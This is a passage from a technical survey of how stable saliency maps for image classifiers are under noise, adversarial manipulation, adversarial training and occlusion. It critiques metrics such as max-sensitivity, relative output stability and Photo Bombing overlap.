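The limit in the second step uses the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The radius is hard to interpret unless the study states which norm it uses. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 0.1 gives a Euclidean distance of about 39, while a Euclidean radius of 0.1 would allow that change in only one value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels out of 255, which is visible noise.

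Sampling gives only a lower bound on max-sensitivity, because the largest change among 50 sampled pictures can't exceed the largest change in the whole neighbourhood and is usually smaller. In the two-pixel example with a gap of 0.15, only about 3 per cent of the neighbourhood lies on the other side of the jump. In about one run out of five, all 50 random samples miss that part, and the estimate is 0 instead of 1.41.

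The definition of max-sensitivity also doesn't require the network's prediction to stay the same, and even faint noise can change it. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that a network misclassified about half the noisy copies of a picture when each pixel was changed by up to 0.05, and 85 per cent when the limit was 0.06. Maps for the misclassified copies would differ partly because the prediction had changed.

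### Why gradients jump in ReLU networks

Each ReLU unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network is a linear function of the image, so its gradient is constant. When a small change to the image switches a unit, the network moves to a neighbouring linear piece with a different gradient. The pieces meet at their border, so the class score can stay almost the same while the gradient map changes abruptly.

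Softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, makes this easier to analyse:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the sharper the bend. With softplus the score has a curvature everywhere, described by its Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives. A small change $\delta$ to the picture changes the gradient map by approximately $H\delta$. For a network with a single unit and weights $w$, the change is at most

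$$\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|\le\frac{\beta}{4}\,\|w\|^2\,\|\delta\|$$

The bound goes to infinity as $\beta$ grows and softplus approaches ReLU. Low curvature guarantees that no small change will disturb the map much, but some small changes may leave the map undisturbed even when curvature is high.

SmoothGrad reduces the jumps by averaging. In the two-pixel example with a gap of 0.01, swapping the two values flips the plain gradient map from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the SmoothGrad map moves only from (0.53, 0.47) to (0.47, 0.53). *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation. The proof covers the exact average, not an average over 50 random copies.

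Smoothing a map could make it less faithful, so Yeh and colleagues also measured infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}E(x)-(S(x)-S(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change large enough to matter, such as the removal of a square patch. The first term is the drop in score that the map predicts, and the second is the actual drop. In an example they give, smoothing reduces infidelity. A function of two inputs rises like a staircase. At the point (20, 11.9), its value is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), so the second input appears irrelevant. But raising that input by 4 raises the value to 18. A heavily smoothed gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts a rise of 2.

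These are their results for photographs, with the gradient and guided backpropagation maps multiplied by the picture:

| Map | CIFAR-10 sensitivity | CIFAR-10 infidelity | ImageNet sensitivity | ImageNet infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.15 | 15.99 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.15 | 13.94 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.08 | 16.03 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 0.90 | 15.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
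| Guided backpropagation | 1.18 | 15.99 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Guided backpropagation, smoothed | 1.15 | 13.93 | 0.41 | 0.15 |

Two unit-length maps with nothing in common (a cosine similarity of 0) are 1.41 apart, so a sensitivity of 1.16 is not far from a complete change. That sensitivity corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.33, compared with 0.83 for the smoothed gradient. On ImageNet, smoothing cut sensitivity by at least half and left infidelity almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, smoothing did not make the gradient more stable.

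Without smoothing, guided backpropagation was hardly more stable than the plain gradient on ImageNet and slightly less stable on CIFAR-10. This is surprising because Nie and colleagues had found that its maps are close to copies of the photograph, which ought to make them stable.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes from Yeh and colleagues' work that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed. The conflict is between fidelity at a single image and fidelity averaged over nearby images. The plain gradient exactly describes how the model's output responds to infinitesimal changes in the image, while a smoothed map usually describes the response to larger changes better.

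### Attacks on the explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the small image changes that most damage an importance map. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. In each of 300 steps, their algorithm moved every pixel value slightly in the direction that most damaged the map, while keeping the total change to any value below a limit. It then returned the most damaging version to which the network still gave the original label. One attack lowered the importance of the 1,000 most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third moved importance to a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third attack moved importance to a cloud above the truck.

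The gradient of a ReLU network is constant between jumps, so it provides no direction for such a search. The researchers therefore computed the steps on a softplus version of the network and tested the altered pictures on the original network.

They also moved each pixel value up or down at random by 8 brightness levels. Even with this noise, fewer than 30 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The overall shape of the maps mostly survived, so some of this loss probably comes from top-k overlap's sensitivity to small shifts. The deliberate attacks did far more damage on every measure, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

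Their analysis of the Hessian explains why random noise is such a weak test. Take a score $S=g(w^\top x)$ with a curved function $g$. A change $\delta$ alters each entry of the gradient map by the proportion

$$\frac{w^{\top}\delta\; g''(w^{\top}x)}{g'(w^{\top}x)}$$

An attacker chooses the sign of each pixel's change to match the sign of its weight, so that the contributions to $w^\top\delta$ add up, whereas with random signs most cancel. If all the weights are equally large and the picture has 150,528 values, the attack is about 388 times as strong as a typical random change. The best of 50 random changes is only about 2.5 times as strong as a typical one, so the sampling procedure above would underestimate the worst case by a factor of roughly 150. Real networks are more complicated, but the factor grows with the number of pixels, and Ghorbani and colleagues did find small CIFAR-10 pictures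 harder to attack than ImageNet photographs.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map imitate any target they chose, including a picture of the sentence "this explanation was manipulated". They minimised

$$\|E(x')-E_{\text{target}}\|^2+\gamma\,\|P(x')-P(x)\|^2$$

where $P$ is the list of class probabilities and $\gamma$ sets how strictly they must stay the same. For each of six explanation methods, they attacked 100 ImageNet photographs on VGG-16, using the map of another photograph as the target. Every picture kept its label, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. The method worked on guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation too, and on three other networks.

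"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" proves that, for a network with softplus activations, the normalised gradient maps of two pictures differ by at most $\beta C$ times the distance between the pictures, measured along the surface on which the score stays constant. $C$ depends on the network's weights, and a smaller $\beta$ makes softplus smoother. The bound suggests defending against attacks by replacing ReLU with softplus while computing the map, with a $\beta$ of about 1. On attacked pictures, this largely restored the original map, and it needs one pass through the network where SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50. Strictly speaking, though, the map then explains the softplus network rather than the ReLU network that made the prediction.

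Ghorbani and colleagues argue that these attacks do not prove the explanation methods are broken, because the gradient map is correct both before and after the attack and the network itself responds differently to the two pictures. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) similarly attributes the high sensitivity of its own explanation method to the network being explained.

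Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already asked whether a heatmap should be stable when the network isn't, and thought it depends on the purpose. An engineer debugging a network wants to see every pixel that influenced it, including noise. Someone who wants to learn about the birds or tumours in the pictures needs the evidence that the network uses consistently, and may want a heatmap that is more stable than the network. A doctor can't tell from a single heatmap which purpose the method was built for.

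### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, tried to allow for cases in which the network reaches the same label by a different route, with different units active inside it. Their metrics divide the relative change in the map by some other change:

$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{\left\|\dfrac{E(x)-E(x')}{E(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\big(D(x,x'),\,\epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

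The maximum covers only neighbours with the same predicted class, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The three versions differ in $D$:

| Metric | What $D$ measures |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Relative change in the picture |
| Relative representation stability | Relative change in the output of a hidden layer |
| Relative output stability | Change in the logits |

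High values of these metrics mean low stability, despite their names. The tests covered six explanation methods and a random control on three tables of personal data, such as credit records, with 50 altered copies of each of 100 records. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output versions of the metrics, by 12.7 per cent on average. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) still uses the metrics as a reference point.

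The formula has problems with pictures that mostly don't arise with tables of a few dozen columns. It divides by each entry of the map separately, so a background pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as a 900 per cent change, while a pixel on the kingfisher's beak that falls from 10 to 5 counts as a 50 per cent change. Relative input stability also divides by the pixel values, which are zero wherever the picture is black.

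When a perturbation leaves the output unchanged, relative output stability depends on the experimenter's choice of $\epsilon_{\min}$. In the two-pixel example, swapping the values 1.01 and 1.00 leaves the score at exactly 1.01, so the denominator is just $\epsilon_{\min}$. The measure also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 improves relative output stability tenfold, even though the label and the relative change in the gradient map stay the same.

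### Adversarial training with feature-map smoothing

If curvature in the network causes unstable maps, training a smoother network should help. Adversarial training shows the network altered pictures, each chosen to raise its error as much as possible within a limit $\epsilon$. Yeh and colleagues derived an upper bound on what this training minimises. For a limit on each pixel value, it is the ordinary error plus

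$$\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla S\|_1+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|\nabla^2 S(x+\delta)\|$$

The first term penalises the sum of the absolute gradient values, which tends to push many of them to nearly zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar mathematical account of why adversarially trained networks have sparse maps. The second term penalises curvature.

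On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues' gradient maps from 2.32 to 0.21. Two maps scaled to unit length can differ by at most 2, so these figures must come from unscaled maps, and part of the drop may just reflect smaller gradients.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They trained three versions of a network on each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easy classes from ImageNet). One version had natural training, one had adversarial training, and one had adversarial training plus a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block. The smoothing block blurs each feature map $A$ with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}$, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

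$$A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(\mathcal{G}(A))$$

They compared maps on 1,000 test pictures per dataset that all three versions classified correctly. The table gives the results for plain gradient maps. The Gini index measures sparsity and runs from 0, when all pixels are equally important, to 1, when only one pixel counts.

| Measure | Dataset | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
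| Accuracy, % | Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | ImageNette | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| Gini index | Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Relative output stability (lower is better) | Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

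To measure input-side stability, they added Gaussian noise to the images, kept the pairs with an unchanged prediction, and compared the maps by SSIM. Adversarial training raised SSIM on all three datasets, and smoothing raised it further, most clearly on ImageNette. Some of this gain could come from sparsity, because SSIM is high wherever both maps are blank. Sparsity can't be the main reason on ImageNette, though, because the Gini index, which measures it, barely changed there.

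Adversarial training worsened output-side stability on every dataset, for both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Bhusal and colleagues describe smoothing as restoring this stability, but in their table it usually recovers only part of the loss. Natural training scored best on two of the three datasets, and on ImageNette a plain averaging filter beat it (2.52 against 2.74, where lower is better).

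The loss may also be smaller than it looks. Adversarial training pushes a network to change its output as little as possible, which shrinks the denominator of relative output stability. For example, if noise changes a naturally trained network's map by 100 per cent and its logits by 0.5, the score is 2. If the same noise changes the adversarially trained network's map by 50 per cent and its logits by 0.1, the score is 5, which is worse even though the map changed half as much. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would show whether this happened.

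The study also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for natural training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. The average rating for whether the map made them trust the classification was 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. When students compared three maps side by side, 58 per cent chose the smoothed version as the most comprehensible. The pictures came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where both adversarially trained networks are about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. The students trusted those networks more because their maps looked cleaner, which is a reason to be wary of treating ratings as evidence that an explanation is good.

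### The same map for every picture

A method that returns the same map for every picture, such as a bright disc in the centre, gets a perfect score on all of these metrics because its map never changes, even when the picture is attacked. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation is optimal for max-sensitivity, and *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* warns against using sensitivity alone for the same reason.

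Nobody would publish a constant map, but a method can move part of the way towards one. Blend a real map with the disc:

$$E_\lambda(x)=\lambda E(x)+(1-\lambda)\,m$$

Before any rescaling, this multiplies max-sensitivity by $\lambda$, so a blend with 10 per cent of the real map is ten times as stable. Bhatt and colleagues looked for the mixture of two explanation methods with the lowest average sensitivity, and argued that the optimum uses only the less sensitive one, which is the disc whenever the disc is one of the two.

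The random control of Agarwal and colleagues shows how a method with no stability scores. Although a constant map always scores zero on these metrics, it would be a useful control at the other extreme because it can also be put through a faithfulness test. The usual response to the problem is to report a faithfulness test alongside the stability score. Yeh and colleagues pair sensitivity with infidelity, while Bhatt and colleagues remove random sets of pixels and correlate each set's total importance with the drop in the network's output. A constant map can do well in either test only by luck, for example when the object is always in the centre.

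An experiment by Yeh and colleagues suggests that stability alone doesn't help people much. They made pictures with a photograph of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one network to rely on the photograph and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanation maps and guessed which half the network had used. They were right 47 per cent of the time with plain gradients and 50 per cent with SmoothGrad, no better than guessing. With the map that minimises infidelity, they were right 88 per cent of the time (28 of 32 answers), but this map had an advantage because the researchers defined infidelity for this test by removing exactly one half of the picture.

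The same objection applies to methods that train networks to produce stable maps. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that keeping a map unchanged under attack doesn't guarantee that the network uses the right features.

Another reply requires the map to change when the prediction does. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan divides each picture into segments of about 50 pixels and uses 5,000 masks to hide random sets of segments. For every mask, the test records how much the class probability changed and how well the new map's pixel ranking correlates with the old one. It then scores each segment by its effect on the prediction and by its effect on the map, and correlates the two sets of scores. A constant map such as the disc loses its advantage, because hiding the kingfisher's beak changes it no more than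 hiding the sky does. But the test compares only the amounts of change, so a method that scrambled its map in proportion to the change in probability would pass even if it never marked the beak.

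## Stability when part of the object is hidden

Faint noise leaves most of the evidence in an image intact, so an explanation map that changes a lot under noise is at least suspicious. A patch over half a kingfisher removes evidence, so even a faithful map has to change, and it is hard to know how much it should. One group of researchers compared the importance of the pixels that stayed visible, and another checked whether the new map avoided the patch.

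### Half-image masking

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, measured what they call robustness to spatial masking:

1. Compute the map $a$ of the whole picture for its class.
2. Make four copies of the picture, and cover the left half of one, the right half of another, then the top and the bottom.
3. Compute the map $\hat a$ of each copy for the same class as before, whatever the network now predicts.
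4. Compare the two maps on the visible pixels only, and divide by the norm of the whole original map.

$$M_{\text{non-robust}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\|a\|}\sqrt{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{visible}}(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}\;\right]$$

The average runs over all pictures and masks, and 0 means that the visible part of the map never changed. The pictures came from CIFAR-10 and from Pascal VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs with a box around each object. The researchers cropped the VOC photographs to these boxes, so half the picture is roughly half the object. These are some of their results (lower is better):

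| Method | VOC, ResNet-50 | VOC, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10, LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.258 | 0.239 | 0.289 | 0.473 |
| CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM | 0.290 | – | 0.376 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.372 | 1.302 |
| Learned mask | 0.518 | 0.607 | 0.447 | 0.472 |
| Plain gradient | 0.548 | 0.362 | 0.752 | 0.503 |
| Gradient times picture | 0.605 | 0.382 | 0.794 | 0.608 |
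| LIME | 1.538 | 3.597 | 3.023 | 6.799 |

Guided backpropagation does best almost everywhere, although it fails the randomisation check. Both results probably occur because its map is nearly a copy of the photograph. Covering the left half of a photograph doesn't alter the right half, so even an edge detector, which uses no network, would score close to 0. Grad-CAM is close behind on most networks, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that it passes randomisation checks, so a low score doesn't show whether a method uses the network.

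A method that returns an empty map for every masked picture is a useful reference point. The visible part of the map then changes by its full strength, so the average change over the four masks can't exceed 0.707. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-56, the plain gradient did worse than that.

LIME did far worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its superpixels, because covering half the picture changes how the software divides the rest. This doesn't easily explain the size of the scores. On LeNet, a score of 6.799 means that the visible half of the new map was, on average, at least six times as strong as the whole original map. Different superpixel outlines would redistribute LIME's weights, but wouldn't obviously make them six times larger. A few pictures whose original maps were close to zero could produce such an average, since the formula divides by the original map's norm. The CAM code, by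 contrast, scaled its maps from 0 to 1, which limits this kind of change in strength.

The network matters too. On the same VOC photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.362 with VGG-16 and 0.548 with ResNet-50.

The protocol also does not check whether the network's prediction stays the same after occlusion. Zhang and colleagues kept the target class fixed to make the comparison fair, but the prediction can still change. If the network calls the kingfisher a jay once its top half is covered, the new map explains the kingfisher score, which no longer decides the label. This may have happened often because half the picture was covered, and without a retention rate, readers cannot tell how much these pairs affect each stability score.

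### A correct map that has to change

A prediction check would not solve the main problem. A simple example of the problem is the function $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$, with both inputs equal to 1 and a hidden input counted as 0. Shapley values average a feature's contribution over all orders of adding the features. If $x_1$ is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ then adds nothing. In the other order, $x_2$ contributes 1 and $x_1$ contributes 0, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

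Now hide $x_1$. The output is still 1, but all of it comes from $x_2$, and the Shapley values become (0, 1). Only $x_2$ is visible, so the non-robustness score is

$$\frac{|0.5-1|}{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}}=0.707$$

Hiding $x_2$ gives the same result. An explanation that is exactly right for both pictures therefore scores worse than every method in the ResNet-50 column except LIME. A map that stayed at (0.5, 0.5) would get a perfect score of 0, even though it would attribute half the output to the hidden input.

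The same thing happens with any method whose entries add up to the class score of the picture minus that of the baseline, such as Shapley values or Integrated Gradients. Suppose the experimenter fills the hidden area with the baseline colour. The hidden pixels then get an importance of zero. Write $H$ for the total importance that they had before, and $V$ and $V'$ for the total over the visible pixels before and after. Then

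$$V'-V = H-\big(S_c(x)-S_c(x_{\text{hidden}})\big)$$

Suppose the entries of an importance map add up to the class score, with a total of 6 on a kingfisher's head and 4 on the rest of the picture. If covering the head lowers the score by 6, the visible total can stay at 4. If the score falls by only 1, the visible total has to rise to 9. The better a network tolerates the occlusion, the more the visible part of such a map has to change, and the less stable the network's explanations look. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM don't have this constraint because their entries don't have to add up to a particular value.

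Occlusion sensitivity does even worse on the max function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this method as a Shapley estimate from a single combination of features, the one in which everything else is visible. Hiding either input alone doesn't change the output, so the map of the full image is (0, 0). Once $x_1$ is hidden, the map is (0, 1), and computing the non-robustness score would require dividing by zero.

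Real photographs contain the same kind of redundancy. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, looked for minimal sets of pixels that preserve the network's original label when a plain colour replaces the rest. They found that many photographs have several such sets. For one photograph that a ResNet-50 labelled "tennis racket", two of the sets included part of the racket, each with a confidence of around 0.23. A third showed part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25.

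Suppose a picture of a starfish has one sufficient region in each quarter, all equally good. Each region then has a Shapley value of 0.25. If half the picture is covered, the values of the two remaining regions rise to 0.5 each, and the correct score is again 0.707.

Networks also differ in how much redundancy they have. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, separated the pixels that are sufficient for a label from those that are necessary for it, and found different patterns in different networks. So the amount an explanation should change when part of the object is hidden probably differs between networks, even for the same photograph.

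One could estimate that amount with Shapley values, which Zhang and colleagues already approximated for another of their metrics, using 100 samples for each VOC picture. The same calculation on the masked pictures would show roughly how far the importance of the visible half should move, and a method could then lose points only for departing from that amount. This would treat Shapley values as the truth, which not everyone accepts, but a score of 0 for no change relies on a much less plausible assumption.

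### Planted occluders

In *Explanations for Occluded Images*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) placed patches over parts of the objects in ImageNet photographs and recorded which pixels they had covered. They named the collection Photo Bombing. In their view, a good explanation does not overlap the patch, so they did not have to decide how much a map should change.

To turn the pixel ranking into a region, they added pixels from the top of the ranking, keeping the rest of the image painted over, until the network returned its original label. They then measured how much of this region lay on the planted patch.

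Their own method comes from a theory of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A pixel has full responsibility for the label if hiding that pixel alone changes the label. Otherwise, one looks for the smallest number $k$ of other pixels that one can hide without changing the label, but that make this pixel decisive. The pixel's responsibility is then

$$r=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and it is 0 if no such group exists. In the max example, $x_1$ becomes decisive once $x_2$ is hidden, so $k=1$ and both inputs have a responsibility of 0.5. With $x_1$ hidden, $x_2$ is decisive by itself and its responsibility rises to 1, exactly as the Shapley values did.

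Exact responsibilities are out of reach for a full-size picture because the problem is NP-complete. The researchers approximate them as follows:

1. Cut the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. Paint over every possible combination of rectangles, 15 in all, run the network on each result, and compute the responsibility of each rectangle.
3. Cut every rectangle with a responsibility above zero into four again. Stop when the rectangles are less than a tenth of the picture high or wide, or when all four have the same responsibility.
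4. Divide each rectangle's responsibility evenly among its pixels.
5. Repeat this for 50 random starting cuts and add up the results.

On 4-by-4-pixel images, which are small enough for an exact calculation, the approximation gave the optimal explanation in more than 96 per cent of cases. The repeated cuts matter most when the evidence is in several pieces. In a photograph of a person standing in front of a bus, the map gradually concentrated on the parts of the bus on either side of the person.

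More than 60 per cent of the causal method's explanations didn't overlap the planted patch. That was about 20 per cent better than RISE, which came second among the eight tools compared. The other six were Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and its variant RAP, the mask-optimising method Extremal, and DeepCover, an earlier tool from the same group. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2021), the first version of the paper, calls the causal method Compositional Explanation Tool and notes that DeepCover's explanations were smaller than RISE's but overlapped the patches much more.

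That first version also tested pictures with a fully visible red panda pasted on top of the scene. Counting an intersection over union above 0.5 as a success, DeepCover found the panda in 76.7 per cent of them, the causal method in 72.3 per cent, Extremal in 70.7 per cent and RISE in 55.8 per cent. RISE had the lowest rate of these four, although it came second when the object was partly hidden.

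Nobody had marked the occluding pixels in the MS-COCO photographs with natural occlusions, so Chockler and colleagues measured the size of the explanation instead. It averaged less than 13 per cent of the picture for their method and 37.8 per cent for DeepCover. However, a small explanation can still lie on the wrong object.

### The later comparison and its chance level

The group now develops the method under the name ReX. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) ran ReX and eight other tools on Photo Bombing pictures with three networks. They placed each patch where it did not change the network's label, which amounts to a prediction-preserving filter. The table gives the share of each explanation that falls outside the patch, and its size column is for ResNet-50.

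| Tool | Size, % of picture | ResNet-50, % outside | ViT, % outside | ConvNeXt, % outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3 | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| KernelSHAP | 66 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 24 | 91 | – | – |
| LIME | 5 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 42 | 88 | 89 | 88 |
| RISE | 8 | 88 | 89 | 90 |
| NoiseTunnel | 16 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| GradientSHAP | 30 | 85 | 88 | 85 |
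| Grad-CAM | 5 | 85 | 92 | 87 |

KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP estimate Shapley values, and NoiseTunnel averages Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the picture.

Scores of 85 to 92 per cent may be no better than chance, because pixels picked at random would also lie mostly outside a small patch. KernelSHAP gives a rough estimate of this chance level. Its explanations cover 66 per cent of the picture with ResNet-50 and 38 per cent with ConvNeXt, but in both cases 92 per cent of the explanation lies outside the patch. Its ranking also looks close to random. In deletion and insertion tests, restoring pixels from the top of the ranking raised the class score about as fast as restoring them from the bottom. If random pixels score about 92 per cent, the patches cover about 8 per cent of the picture, and most of the other tools score below chance.

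That doesn't necessarily mean those tools treated the patch as evidence. The patches lie on the object, and so does a sensible explanation, so even a good map with slightly blurred edges would overlap the patch more often than random pixels would. The uncovered photographs in Photo Bombing allow a better control. One could measure how much of the same tool's explanation of the uncovered photograph falls where the patch will later be. If the tool works correctly, its explanation should move away from that area once the patch is there. ReX is well above any plausible chance level, and its lead holds on all three networks.

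The size of an explanation depends heavily on the network. ReX needed 3 per cent of the picture for ResNet-50 and 14 per cent for ViT. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which applies ReX to many networks, notes that almost every picture ReX makes is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the network was trained on. It treats the size of the pixel set as a sign of how robust the network is to such pictures. A large explanation may therefore reflect the network's trouble with painted-over pictures more than it reflects the explanation method.

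The 2026 paper also redefines a pixel's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it. In the max example, each input suffices by itself, so the map is (1, 1). Hiding $x_1$ changes it to (0, 1). The visible input keeps its value, so the half-image score is 0 instead of 0.707. Both versions are correct by their own definitions. When the remaining evidence has to produce the output alone, a map of contributions must change, but a map of what would suffice can keep the same values for the visible inputs. A single stability score therefore measures different things for the two kinds of map.

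### Whether the network ignores the occluder

Photo Bombing treats any importance on the patch as an error, which assumes that the network doesn't use the patch. Zhang and colleagues had already objected to tests that add an irrelevant object and require it to get zero importance, because the network may have learned to use such objects. If it has, a faithful map assigns importance to the object and scores worse.

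The tennis player's shorts show that the worry is realistic, at least for natural occluders. If the player stands in front of the racket, a person would call the player an occluder, but that ResNet-50 may use the shorts as evidence of a racket, in which case a faithful map should mark them. A bird-watcher's hand in front of a kingfisher could also serve as evidence of the bird if many training photographs showed birds held in the hand.

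Black rectangles are safer, but they can still affect class scores. ImageNet has a class for computer monitors, and a black rectangle in a photograph of a desk could well raise the monitor score. The patch can also lower the score for the correct class. A method that reports absolute values would then rank the patch near the top and be marked down, even though that ranking is correct.

Placing the patch where it does not change the predicted label rules out only the worst cases, because the class score can change a lot while the label stays the same. A direct check would be to repaint the patch in several colours and record the class score each time. If the score hardly changes, the network is probably not responding to the patch as an object, although the patch's outline could still affect the output. Images whose score changes a lot should be left out or reported separately.

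The only colour that Chockler and colleagues varied in 2021 was the masking colour, which their method uses to hide regions. Varying it from black to white changed the average overlap with the patches by less than 4 per cent. When the masking colour matches the patch, painting over the patch changes nothing, so the patch gets no responsibility, whatever the network does with it. The small effect suggests that such matches explain little of the method's lead.

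Overlap also doesn't measure which pixels the map marks outside the patch. A map that marked only the sky would have no overlap with a patch on the bird. Adding pixels until the label returns catches the most obvious cases, because a ranking that starts with the sky has to include most of the picture before the network predicts "kingfisher".

### Choosing the occluder

An experimenter who hides part of an object has to choose the patch's size, position and appearance, and whether it covers the evidence or the background. Each choice can change the stability score as much as switching explanation methods.

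Studies can set the size of the hidden patch relative to the image or to the object. *Beyond Patches* (2025) uses rectangles that cover 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the image. If a kingfisher's box fills 15 per cent of a photograph, the smallest rectangle can hide two thirds of the box, and the largest has twice the box's area. *Readout is not Recovery* (2026), which studies how models that process both images and text cope with damaged images, instead defines the patch's area as a share $\rho$ of the object's box. This makes patches comparable across small and large objects. A patch with the same proportions as the box has sides $\sqrt{\rho}$ times as long, or 63 per cent as long when $\rho=0.4$.

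The same study places the patch at random inside the box, but a patch with sides more than half as long as the box's always covers the centre. This happens whenever $\rho$ is above 0.25. The corners usually stay visible, so the test is quite different for methods that favour the centre and methods that favour the outline. Half-image masking is more even because it hides every pixel in exactly two of the four copies.

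A patch can be a plain rectangle or ellipse, or a real object such as a person or a branch. *Readout is not Recovery* fills its patches with the mean colour of the image. Plain patches are easy to reproduce and unlikely to resemble another class. Real objects are closer to the occlusion found outside the laboratory, but they add visual features of their own, and the explanation map may change because of those features rather than because of what they hide.

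An occlusion experiment can show different things depending on whether it covers evidence or background. *Beyond Patches* centres each rectangle on the region that most activated the network being tested, and measures accuracy. Its own network, PCMNet, lost accuracy more gradually than two rivals that rely on small fixed patches. But PCMNet uses wider regions, so a rectangle of a given size probably hides a smaller share of its evidence. The occluders also differed between networks. A stability test that covered the top-ranked pixels of each method's own map would have the same flaw, because each method would get a different picture. It would also be close to a deletion test. A box or outline drawn by a person avoids this, because it is the same for every method.

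Background patches are useful as a control. Covering a piece of sky should barely change the importance assigned to the kingfisher's breast. If it changes that importance as much as covering the head does, the change can't come from lost evidence, so either the explanation method is erratic or the network is reacting to the patch itself. *Readout is not Recovery* includes partial occlusion, full masking of the object and background damage as separate conditions.

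The study also makes each damaged picture once and reuses it in every condition, so differences between conditions can't come from where the patch was placed. It doesn't test explanation maps, but its design would suit such a test. Each explanation method would get the same photographs, covered either by a patch sized to the object or by a patch of equal area on the background, and the experimenter would report how far the class score fell in each. If the patch has the baseline colour, the sum rule for visible importance uses that drop to predict how much the total of a Shapley or Integrated Gradients map should change.

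## Stability under rotation, corruption and distribution shift

Rotation is a cleaner test of stability than occlusion. When a patch hides half a kingfisher, nobody knows exactly what the new explanation map should look like. Turning the photograph upside down keeps all the evidence, so if the network responds exactly as it did to the original, the correct map is the old map turned upside down. Corruption and a change of camera are harder to judge because they keep the object but alter its appearance, and researchers often have no second picture of the same object for comparison.

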